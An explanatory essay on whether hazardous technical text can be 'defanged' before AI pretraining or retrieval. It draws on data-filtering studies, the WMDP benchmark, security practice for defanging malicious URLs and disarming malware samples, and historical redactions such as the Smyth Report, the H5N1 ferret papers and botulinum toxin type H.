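# Defanging hazardous technical text for AI training and retrieval

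## What the proposal is and what it assumes

In computer security, defanging means altering a malicious link, address or file so that people can still recognise it but can't activate it by accident. For example, an analyst writing up an attack might defang the attackers' web address so that colleagues can identify it without accidentally clicking on it. The proposal is to apply the same idea to technical text that language models learn from or look things up in. A human or automatic editor would remove the specifics someone would need to carry out an attack or make a weapon, but keep the explanation of what the hazard is, why it works and how people recognise and counter it. If this worked, a model that was only given the edited text could discuss a danger and help people defend against it without being able to reproduce it.

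### Two routes into a model

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, called the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 500 billion tokens from some 410 million documents. The model can then run without the documents, because whatever it learned from them is stored in the parameters. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text, changes the parameters in the same way.

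Text can also reach a model while it is answering a question. Many systems can search a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents that might be a company's files or the whole web, and place what they find next to the user's question. The model uses this text without any change to its parameters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same study by one of the groups behind it, describes two tests that separate these routes. The model has only its parameters to rely on in the closed-book test, while in the open-book test it is also given a passage containing the answer.

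An editor who wants to keep a detail out of a model's parameters has to catch it before training starts, because removing it later is hard. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, notes that existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove information fully without damaging other abilities. Retraining from scratch is expensive, too. The pretraining runs for the O'Brien study were covered by a computing contract worth $476,000, even though the models were small. By contrast, the operator of a retrieval corpus can change a document at any time and show different versions to different users.

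Editing before training is most appealing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add other protections; *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training interventions, content classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove the protections that sit outside it, and the developer cannot take the release back, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the curation of training data a state-of-the-art method for keeping models benign when other people modify them. It also puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the dangerous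 abilities that worry developers in closed models may soon appear in open-weight ones.

### What would go and what would stay

Much technical writing is dual-use: it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. In computer security, a vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or input that turns the flaw into an actual intrusion, and the payload is the part of the attack that then does the harm, for example by spying on the machine or crashing it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes finding a flaw and writing the exploit for it as frequently the hardest part of an attack, one that can take years when the target is valuable. But once someone has packaged the exploit into a ready-made tool, much less skilled people can use it.

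A working tool for exploiting a flaw helps an attacker far more than an explanation of the same flaw. The explanation gives concept-level knowledge, which covers what a hazard is, why it works, and how people recognise or counter it. The tool provides operational detail, the specifics someone would need to carry out the harmful act. Defanging would remove the operational detail from a text and keep the concept-level knowledge.

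An early version of the idea left out much more. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a LessWrong forum post, argued for dropping offensive cybersecurity from the training of leading models altogether, including whole classes of vulnerability and even the standard mitigations against them. Its author expected that a small classifier could easily find such text and that most legitimate users would never miss it. More recent work aims to be more selective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the goal as reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can remove text that precisely, because some of the information that would help a malicious user also serves legitimate ones.

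### The five premises

Written out as an argument, the proposal rests on five premises:

1. An editor can separate the dangerous part of a text from the concept it serves.
2. Developers can find and remove such parts at the scale of a training corpus without ruining the rest.
3. A model that knows the concept cannot work out the missing part.
4. Nobody supplies the missing part later, through retrieval or further training.
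5. Defenders keep what they need.

If all five assumptions hold, a model trained on the edited text can explain the hazard but cannot reproduce it, and the people who protect others from the hazard lose little.

Separating detail from concept (premise 1) is sometimes easy. *CTIGuardian* (2025) describes a system that removes private data from threat intelligence, which is written information about attackers and their methods. In one example, the system removes the email and network addresses from a sentence about an attack through doctored Office documents but keeps the account of how the attack works. Its purpose is privacy, but defanging would require a very similar operation. Addresses are easy to remove because they have a recognisable format and the explanation reads just as well without them. This is harder with a laboratory method, which has no such format and whose dangerous step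 may be the same one that makes the explanation intelligible.

It is at least possible to write down a rule for identifying hazardous text. To collect hacking texts, Li and colleagues had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10. A passage counted as offensive if it contained procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an operation. Textbook material on the same subject did not count if it stopped short of that. The researchers kept only passages rated 9 or higher, and their instructions allowed for texts that clearly belonged to neither class, so they evidently expected a middle ground. A defanging editor would have to decide what to do with every passage in it.

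The difficulty with premise 2 is that no team of experts can read 410 million documents. A program that uses little compute per document has to sort them instead, and it will miss some dangerous passages and damage some harmless ones. The LessWrong author wasn't very worried about the missed passages, arguing that models learn inefficiently from examples and would learn little from the few that remained. That is a guess, but experiments can test it.

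Defanging risks violating premise 3, that the model cannot work out what is missing, while plain deletion mostly avoids this risk. A filter that removes a whole subject leaves a model little to reason from. A defanged text deliberately keeps the explanation of why something works, and a good explanation narrows down what the missing piece could be. The premise should also get weaker as models get better at reasoning. The LessWrong post's author allowed for this, expecting models strong enough to invent attack techniques to arrive later than other sources of danger, and valued the exclusion partly for the time it would gain.

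Whether somebody supplies the detail later (premise 4) depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a closed model decides which documents the model can search and who may fine-tune it, while the developer of an open-weight model controls neither. Cleaning the pretraining corpus also doesn't change the documents a model may look up later, so a developer who wants to keep the detail out of both must clean them separately.

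The first objection to premise 5, that defenders keep what they need, came in the comments under the LessWrong post. One reader replied that a model with no knowledge of security would write insecure code, and that people in a hurry would put it on the internet anyway. The author answered that writing safe code requires knowledge of common vulnerabilities, which should probably stay in the training data of models that write code, but that exploitation techniques are irrelevant to ordinary developers. This was a concession, since the original list had excluded classes of vulnerability, and it comes close to defanging. But it addresses only the needs of programmers. People who test defences for a living may have more use for exploitation techniques. The post names penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, among those who would want them, and suggests that they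 train narrower models of their own.

Efforts to satisfy one premise can also undermine another. An editor worried that the model will infer the missing step can cut more of the surrounding explanation, but each further cut makes the text less useful to defenders. Each premise can be partly true, so it is useful to find out how far it holds and against whom. If a model fills the gap only some of the time, or only with an expert steering it, the edit still hinders a novice.

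### Testing on safer knowledge

The most direct test of all this would question a model about real operational detail, but the test itself would then be hazardous. Governments and AI companies run evaluations of hazardous capabilities, but Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that these were private, which kept other researchers from building on them. Published work relies instead on proxy benchmarks, which test safer knowledge close to the hazardous kind. EleutherAI says that using proxies allowed it to be fairly open about its data and results.

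Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. The writers aimed to test knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and the team worked with outside lawyers to check the set against US export controls.

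Li and colleagues tested whether a model's score on the public WMDP questions indicates how it would score on more hazardous ones. Their screening had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They put these privately to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after applying an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal handling of hazardous text. Both times, the model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, and the researchers concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive questions.

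This is some evidence, but weaker than it first appears. It comes from one small model in one subject, and the unlearning method also lowered the model's score on general virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance. A method that removes knowledge across a whole area will lower scores on both a proxy and its target, even if the two are only loosely related. Defanging is meant to be much more selective, and the results on the private questions don't show that WMDP would detect such a selective change.

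An uncorrected score on the full WMDP biology set also mixes knowledge with test-taking skill in unknown proportions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They then gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models still got between 50% and 55% right. (One of the three had a training cutoff before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers.) All three guessed correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers set those aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. Their own model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the rest. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options side by side, and they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

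Even a clean WMDP score covers only part of what an attacker would need. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that WMDP measures only whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise notes that its own chemistry result does not establish whether the model would give dangerous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with several steps. A model that fails questions on the groundwork probably lacks the knowledge that builds on it, unless someone supplies a document containing that knowledge, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. High scores are now common. The four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) score between 78% and 86% on the biology part.

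A further problem for defanging is that WMDP tests what the same preparedness report calls "dual-use conceptual knowledge", and defanging is meant to preserve conceptual knowledge. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both score their filtered models on WMDP and count a lower score as success. That is reasonable if the goal is a model ignorant of the subject, but if the goal is a model that understands the hazard and lacks only the operational detail, the same drop could mean that the filter removed the wrong material. A proper test of defanging would need two sets of questions about the same hazards, one on how they work and one on harmless stand-ins for the operational detail. Success would be a high score on the first set and a low score on the second. WMDP's categories make a small part of this distinction, since 127 of the chemistry questions cover general knowledge and 271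 of the cybersecurity questions cover background, but a single overall score combines these with the other questions.

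## How security analysts defang malicious indicators and files

Security teams constantly share indicators of compromise, which are pieces of data that point to malicious activity. An indicator might be a web address, an email address, the IP address of a computer on the internet, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Analysts put indicators into emails, chat messages, PDF reports and blog posts, where colleagues read them and programs collect them. Some of the web addresses still lead to the attackers' sites, so they are risky to handle.

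### The accidents that defanging prevents

Grimminck (2026) sets out the convention and the reasons for it in *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators*. Many programs turn any text that looks like a web address into a link. An analyst who clicks on one by mistake may download malware. The visit can also reveal the analyst's IP address and employer to the attackers, or warn them that somebody is investigating the link. Sometimes this happens without a click, because some mail and web systems open links automatically to scan them or show a preview.

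It's unclear how often these accidents happen. Grimminck explains how they come about but gives no figures. In *Early Review of draft-grimminck-safe-ioc-sharing-10* (May 2026), Tim Bray wrote that he was a little surprised anyone needed the document, since he would have expected security people to have guardrails already, but he was willing to assume that the demand was real. In a 2016 discussion at OASIS, a data standards organisation, one participant asked whether live indicators had ever caused trouble and wondered if defanging was a solution in search of a problem. But defanging a link takes almost no effort, so it can be worth doing even if accidents are rare.

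### From "hxxp" to square brackets

A web address begins with a scheme, usually "http" or "https", which tells software how to open it. For years analysts defanged links by misspelling the scheme as "hxxp" and putting brackets around the dots. People could read the result easily, but programs had trouble because analysts used different styles. Some wrote "hXXp" or "h\*\*p", and some put round brackets around the dots instead of square ones. A program built to read one style could fail to recover an address written in another, so the address might never reach a company's list of blocked sites.

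An early version of the specification, *A Standard for Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2025), tried to fix this by making "hxxp" compulsory. But misspelling has other drawbacks. Every scheme needs its own misspelling, so the 2025 version also had to turn "ftp" into "fxp". "Hxxp" is also a valid scheme name, provisionally listed in the official registry, so the syntax of web addresses does not mark it as defanged. In April 2026 Grimminck told reviewers that he had set out to document existing practice, but that older methods such as swapping characters did not scale.

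The current version puts square brackets around the scheme instead. A scheme's name can't contain a bracket, so software that follows the rules for web addresses will not accept the result as an address, and the same edit works for every scheme. For example, to defang `https://malicious-host.example/path`, which uses an ending reserved for examples, the editor or program first brackets the scheme, giving `[https]`. It then looks for an @ sign before the site's name, finds none, and brackets the dot in the name. It checks whether the path contains another address but otherwise leaves the path alone, because changing dots there could alter a file name. The result is `[https]://malicious-host[.]example/path`.

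Other indicators get the same treatment:

| Indicator | Original | Defanged |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | `phish@target.example` | `phish[@]target[.]example` |
| IP address, older format (IPv4) | `192.0.2.1` | `192[.]0[.]2[.]1` |
| IP address, newer format (IPv6) | `2001:db8::1` | `2001[:]db8[:][:]1` |
| Web address with another inside it | `http://example.com/r?url=http://evil.example` | `[http]://example[.]com/r?url=[http]://evil[.]example` |

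The IPv6 row is a late addition. The 2025 version required editors to leave the colons in IPv6 addresses untouched. During the 2026 review, Martin Dürst objected that if attackers could use the other kinds of address, they could surely use IPv6 addresses too. Grimminck changed the rule and tested a program that followed the new one on 879 addresses from a public test collection.

If someone brackets the dots in a web address but leaves "https" unchanged, software may still turn the text into a link. Grimminck warns that this partial defanging creates a false sense of security. Even a fully defanged address may show up as a link in a PDF.

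The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The September 2026 version expires on 13 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. The draft is not yet an RFC, the form in which finished specifications appear. Grimminck has submitted it independently for publication as an informational RFC, so publication would not make it an Internet Standard or a statement of the IETF's consensus. Bray rated the May version as ready apart from small points and said that as a developer he could implement it without much difficulty.

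### Reversing the edit

Defanging has to be reversible because defenders need the original address, for example to block it or search their records for visits to it. Grimminck defines the aim as preventing automatic activation, "not to conceal the content from human readers", and describes both defanging and its reversal. Refanging restores a defanged item to its working form. For a link, this means removing the brackets or changing an old "hxxp" back to "http". A program must write the restored address somewhere that cannot open it or display it as a link, and Grimminck recommends doing this in an isolated environment.

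Restoring the original address exactly is difficult. Web addresses can represent a character by a percent sign and a code, and the code for @ is `%40`. Under the May 2026 rules, a program decoded this before adding brackets, so `http://user%40attacker.example` became `[http]://user[@]attacker[.]example`. Removing the brackets then gave `http://user@attacker.example`, which is a different address. The September version leaves the code unchanged, but it describes a remaining problem. If the original path already contains one of the bracketed symbols, refanging will change it, so an attacker who controls the path could make a reported address turn into another one. Bray worried that people could easily break the reversibility by editing defanged text by hand.

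In program code, `[.]` is a common way to write a literal dot in a search pattern. A tool that removed these brackets everywhere would silently damage the code, so Grimminck advises reversing defanging only in complete indicators. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of code, so a careless rule would damage them even though web addresses are easy to find.

### A label for defanged data

Threat data also circulates in machine-readable formats. One is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a language maintained by OASIS for describing cyber threats and the traces they leave. A STIX file describes each item, such as a web address or an email message, as an object with named properties. Version 2.1, from 2021, includes a property called "defanged", which records whether the object's data is defanged. lmodel's *Slot*, a page from an independent model of the standard, lists this property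 among those common to all observable objects, so it also appears on objects that can't be clicked, such as digital certificates and Windows registry keys.

In 2016 discussions at OASIS, people working on the standard doubted that defanged data should be stored at all. One participant called it really bad practice in a system built so that machines could act on live data. On this view, a program should defang data when displaying it to a person. Another participant saw a rough consensus at OASIS against supporting defanging, and Bret Jordan, a security architect, moved to put the question to a ballot. Organisations also defanged data in different ways, so a program could reverse the edit automatically only if the record specified the method, as one contributor pointed out.

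The property that ended up in STIX 2.1 records only whether someone defanged the data, not how. A copy of a Python library for the format, hosted by the operating system project DragonFly BSD, defines the property as a true-or-false value that defaults to false.

Someone assembling a training corpus could still use the label. An object marked true contains defanged data and can go in as it is. An object marked false may hold either a live address or a defanged one whose author never set the value, so the corpus builder would have to check the text. Grimminck's draft would help, since it includes a formal grammar for recognising defanged strings. But the label covers only STIX objects, and much of what a language model learns about attacks comes from ordinary prose in reports and blog posts, which has no such label. Grimminck intends his bracketed form for such prose and says that it does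 not replace STIX's structured objects.

### Disarmed malware files

Analysts also need to share the malicious files themselves. They commonly put a file in a password-protected archive so that nobody runs it by accident. Contributors to an OASIS discussion called these "defanged" malware samples and proposed including the decryption key in the STIX record, and OASIS's schema has a field for it. Analysts can share the key with the file because the password is meant to stop a colleague from opening the file by mistake, not to keep it secret.

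In 2020 the security company Sophos and its partner ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a dataset for training machine-learning programs to recognise malware. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* explains that most researchers in the field had tested their methods on private collections, which made their results impossible to compare. An earlier public dataset, EMBER, covered only about a million files and provided measurements taken from them instead of the files themselves. SOREL-20M covers 19.7 million Windows programs, roughly half of them malicious. Researchers get measurements and other descriptive data for all of the programs, but they can download only the malicious ones.

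The publishers disarmed these programs before release by changing a little of the information that Windows reads before running each file, so that it would not start by accident. They left almost everything else in place, so a researcher can study nearly all of a malicious program. The dataset's entry in Amazon's registry of open data, Sophos AI's *Sophos/ReversingLabs 20 Million malware detection dataset*, describes the files as "disarmed but otherwise complete".

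Sophos AI argued that it would take "knowledge, skill, and time" to get the samples running again. The company admitted that a skilled attacker might still learn techniques from them or use them to assemble attack tools, but it thought this risk was small for reasons unrelated to the disarming. Attackers already had easier, faster and cheaper sources of malware. The samples had also been in circulation for some time, so the servers they were built to contact had probably shut down, and antivirus products would probably recognise the vast majority of them. The company concluded that the collection would help researchers building defences much more than it would help attackers.

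This is the publishers' assessment of their own release, and much of it is based on expectation rather than measurement. Still, the reasoning is plausible for old, widely available malware. It would not apply to a text containing a dangerous detail that is hard to find elsewhere, because most of the protection would then have to come from the edit itself. The point about skill may also be outdated, because Sophos AI was writing in 2020 about people who would need their own expertise, and a capable coding model could now supply some of it.

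Sophos AI extracted descriptive data from the dataset's files before disarming the malicious ones. If it had disarmed them first, the same alteration would have appeared in the data for every malicious file and no harmless one. A program trained on that data could have scored almost perfectly by spotting the alteration, without learning anything about malware. An editor who marks only the dangerous items in a training corpus of text creates a similar shortcut.

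### What this editing changes for a language model

A language model can memorise strings in its training data. If a threat report contains a live malicious address, a model trained on it might later print that address in an answer, and the chat program might turn it into a link. Training on the defanged version makes this less likely, because a model that repeats the address word for word will include the brackets, and the address won't open. Defanging the reports would also help models that browse the web, because a tool that automatically opens every address in a retrieved document would skip a defanged one, just as a mail scanner would.

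How much this helps depends on where the malicious addresses in a model's answers come from. Analysts often defang the addresses in threat reports already. Attackers' own pages, spam comments and malicious code contain live addresses that nobody has marked, and a corpus builder would have to find them by comparing the text with lists of known malicious sites. Those lists go out of date, because an attacker can take over an innocent site after a model's training has finished, and a hacked site can become safe again once its owner cleans it up. A model can also make up a plausible, unregistered address, which an attacker could then register, and editing the training text can't remove that address because it was never there.

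Checking addresses as the model produces them would deal with more of these cases. An output filter can use an up-to-date list, and it works whether the model memorised an address, found it in a document, or invented one that an attacker has since registered. The OASIS participants wanted something similar when they argued for storing live data and defanging it on display. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on such a filter, because it sits outside the model. For those models, editing the training text still helps somewhat, because it makes ordinary users less likely to come across a live link by accident.

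If every malicious address in the corpus has brackets and no harmless one does, the model may also learn to treat brackets as a sign of danger, which the editor did not intend. This could be useful when the model processes a threat report, but it could also lead the model to treat a malicious address as safe because nobody had bracketed it. Sophos AI's order of work avoided this shortcut.

Defanging doesn't keep a malicious address from anyone who wants it. Apart from the awkward cases above, reversing it gives an address that leads to the same place as the original, so the defanged text contains everything the original did. A model can learn to do this reversal the same way it learns anything else. The Internet-Draft is public and includes about forty worked examples, some of them in the reverse direction, and security writing contains many defanged addresses with explanations of how to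 read them. The variety of spellings that confuses simple programs probably matters less to a model, which doesn't need an exact match to recognise a pattern.

People who use models to process threat reports want them to read defanged addresses and restore them, because a blocklist entry with brackets in it blocks nothing. They also need to be careful about where the restored address appears. A chat window that makes links clickable is the kind of place where Grimminck forbids refanging. It would be safer for the model to identify the indicators and for a small, tested program to convert them and write them to a file. Fixed rules are also more predictable than a model, which might change a character in a long address while copying it.

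Defanging links shows that an editor can sometimes make a dangerous item inert without changing the explanation around it. A report with defanged links teaches a model as much about the attack as the original would, and defenders can restore the links in a moment. But the convention doesn't support the larger proposal's premise that a model cannot work out the missing part, because defanging removes no information. Disarming a file is a little harder to undo, since that takes some expertise, but a skilled person can still study the malicious code. To stop a determined reader, an editor has to remove information from the text, as scientists and journals have occasionally done with dangerous research.

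## How sensitive details have been withheld from published research

Redaction means withholding chosen details from a text while publishing the rest. Unlike defanging, it is meant to conceal. To undo it, a reader must have the missing details or be able to rebuild them, for example from knowledge of the field or by repeating the experiment. Whether a redaction works therefore depends on what its readers already know and whom they can ask.

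### The principles of the atomic bomb

In August 1945, days after dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built them. It became known as the Smyth Report, after the physicist who wrote it, Henry DeWolf Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that the decision to publish had support both from people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and from people who wanted to tell it as little as possible. The second group thought that too many people knew about the project for complete secrecy to last, and that an official account would set a limit on what everyone else could disclose.

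Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, drew up a rule for what the report could include. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces its three groups of tests:

1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
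3. It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

According to Quist, information had to pass at least one test in each group. The original wording joins the groups with "and" and then "or", so it could also mean that passing the first group and either of the others was enough. On both readings, the rule favours facts that outsiders could have found themselves, since publishing those reveals little. The report also left out anything about the actual construction of a bomb.

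*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses Smyth's letters to show what was cut from the chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Basic nuclear physics stayed in. Smyth could state the general problem of weapon design but had to remove the approaches to solving it. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry out, because the average scientist could hardly do that work without materials he couldn't get. Smyth admitted he was not entirely sure how to apply this criterion. Groves also wanted more names in the report, because he feared people who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

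The cuts made the report's account of the project unbalanced. The Hanford plutonium works had used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs, and for years Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists whose work had been left out. Someone who learned about the project only from the report would have overestimated the role of physics, and a model trained on redacted text could pick up the same kind of distortion.

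Still, Smyth separated the principles from much of the working detail. He gave two examples of secrets he had left out, one about a component of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and one about a physical effect that nearly stopped Hanford from operating. He considered such information "of enormous value to men trying to build atomic weapons" but of little importance for understanding the project. He could leave it out partly because building a bomb took a huge industrial effort, with many problems that a general account could skip.

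It's harder to tell how much the redaction achieved. *Penn Exploring Sensitive Topics Fission*, a reader's letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, describes a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had not worked on the bomb but wanted to understand the physics behind the Smyth Report. They held seminars and turned their notes into a book, which security concerns delayed from 1946 to 1948. The group agreed to drop its discussion of implosion, one of the bomb designs. The Smyth Report had omitted implosion, so the group had evidently learned something about it elsewhere or worked it out.

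Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much other countries had gained from American publications or from spying. He suspected that both mattered less than the basic principles, which scientists knew before the project began, and the certainty that a bomb could work, which Hiroshima had revealed. He pointed out that the United States officially released nothing about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union still built one quickly. On this view, withholding details could delay other countries by a few months, or perhaps a year or two. It also means that some of the information most useful to a bomb-maker was in the basic concepts, which a redactor cannot cut while still informing the public.

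### Two bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, two teams had papers under review about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo had submitted to *Nature*. Both teams had modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals.

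The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises it on research open to misuse, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, beginning with the announcement of 20 December 2011. In January, the board's members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They hoped the world would learn of the danger and prepare for it without learning how to create it, which is very close to the aim of defanging technical text for a model.

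The details would also help health officials who monitor wild viruses know which dangerous mutations to look for. The government therefore promised to create a secure way of giving the full information to people with a legitimate need for it. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government did so.

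This plan failed at a meeting that the World Health Organization (WHO) held in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The 22 participants read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They discussed who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how to send the material safely to laboratories around the world, and whether it would stay confidential after it arrived. National and international laws made all of this harder. The meeting's report, in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council collection, calls the practical problems of limiting access "insurmountable", and the participants did not think anyone could set up a working system in the short term.

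Some participants also doubted that the redaction would conceal much, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing information without much difficulty. Butler quotes Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, as saying that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) add in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board's recommendation. The Geneva group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given the urgent public health needs, but accepted that future papers might require it.

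The participants were mainly flu researchers. They were well placed to judge what a colleague could infer, but many also had a professional interest in open publication. They had also read the full papers, which makes missing details seem easier to infer. A better test would have been to ask qualified outsiders to reconstruct those details from the redacted versions alone. The meeting's report describes no such test.

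### The reversal of March 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence had also strengthened the case that the data would help people monitor wild viruses. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

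The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper showed that his modified viruses did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that publishing it would therefore directly enable misuse. They also expected less benefit from publication. Wild viruses might evolve along other paths, so attention to the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

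Michael Osterholm, one of the six, wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that organised the meeting, to object to how it had been run. The letter leaked, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the research centre he directed, summarises it. Osterholm argued that NIH had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the outcome it got. He said that the experts who spoke about repeating the experiments did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the decision would affect their own work, and that nobody independent had assessed whether people without great expertise or resources could copy the experiments. The board had not heard from anyone doing frontline monitoring of H5N1, he wrote, and the classified security briefing was practically useless. He also said Fouchier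 had told the meeting about a further result, which would soon force the board to face the same problem again.

NIH's Amy Patterson rejected these charges in a written reply, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality and had discussed at length whether the papers would enable misuse. She also said that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented expertise in monitoring, and that many members had found the briefing helpful. She added that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda and that NIH had received no suggestions from him for other experts. By his own account, however, he had recommended several people and NIH had not invited them.

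Members who voted for full publication may still have preferred redaction. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out redaction before the meeting, so members had to choose between full publication and none. The board still wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly dangerous and transmissible. It also urged the government to quickly develop a way to share sensitive findings with selected researchers and health officials. The government accepted the recommendations in April, and both papers were eventually published in full.

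### A toxin gene that one laboratory kept

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the extremely potent poison that causes botulism. The team had found it in a sample from a sick baby and called it type H. Antitoxins existed for all seven previously known types, but the team reported that none of them worked against type H. According to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the team left the toxin's gene sequence out of their papers so that nobody could make it before an effective antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, which normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, made an exception.

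David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the editors consulted, supported the decision in NPR's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014), pointing out there would be no defence if someone misused the toxin. One of the journal's reviewers disagreed. Quoted in NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), the reviewer accepted that immediate release was too risky but thought the paper would have little value for medicine or biodefence without the sequence. The reviewer wanted the authors to wait a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publish everything.

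The gene sequence was much easier to keep secret than the bird flu details, because a reader can't deduce it from a description of what the toxin does, and Arnon's laboratory controlled the bacterium that produced the toxin. To guard against hackers, his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. Arnon also worried that someone could request the sequence under California's public records law. He encouraged the journal to publish an editorial supporting the decision to withhold it.

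But Arnon also withheld the bacterium and its sequence from people trying to protect the public. NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first asked for the bacterium in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. Federal officials wanted to test whether stockpiled antitoxins and vaccines under development would work against the new toxin. They had not recommended keeping the sequence secret, and the California department later admitted it was wrong to tell the media that they had. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked for the sequence. He said that even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose poisoned patients, and he doubted that the sequence was enough to make a weapon.

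Without the sequence or the bacterium, other laboratories could not check whether the toxin was new. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that some of the team's experiments were not decisive. Rummel suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of known types. The editors replied to Johnson that they had never meant to keep useful information from reputable scientists and had expected the team to share its data and strains. There was no procedure for this sharing, so access depended on Arnon.

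Once the CDC had the bacterium, its scientists found that the toxin was indeed a hybrid of parts resembling types A and F, and that existing antitoxin could neutralise it. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported their conclusion in December 2014. That month, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence, about 14 months after the original announcement. They already knew the CDC's preliminary results, which made the release seem less risky.

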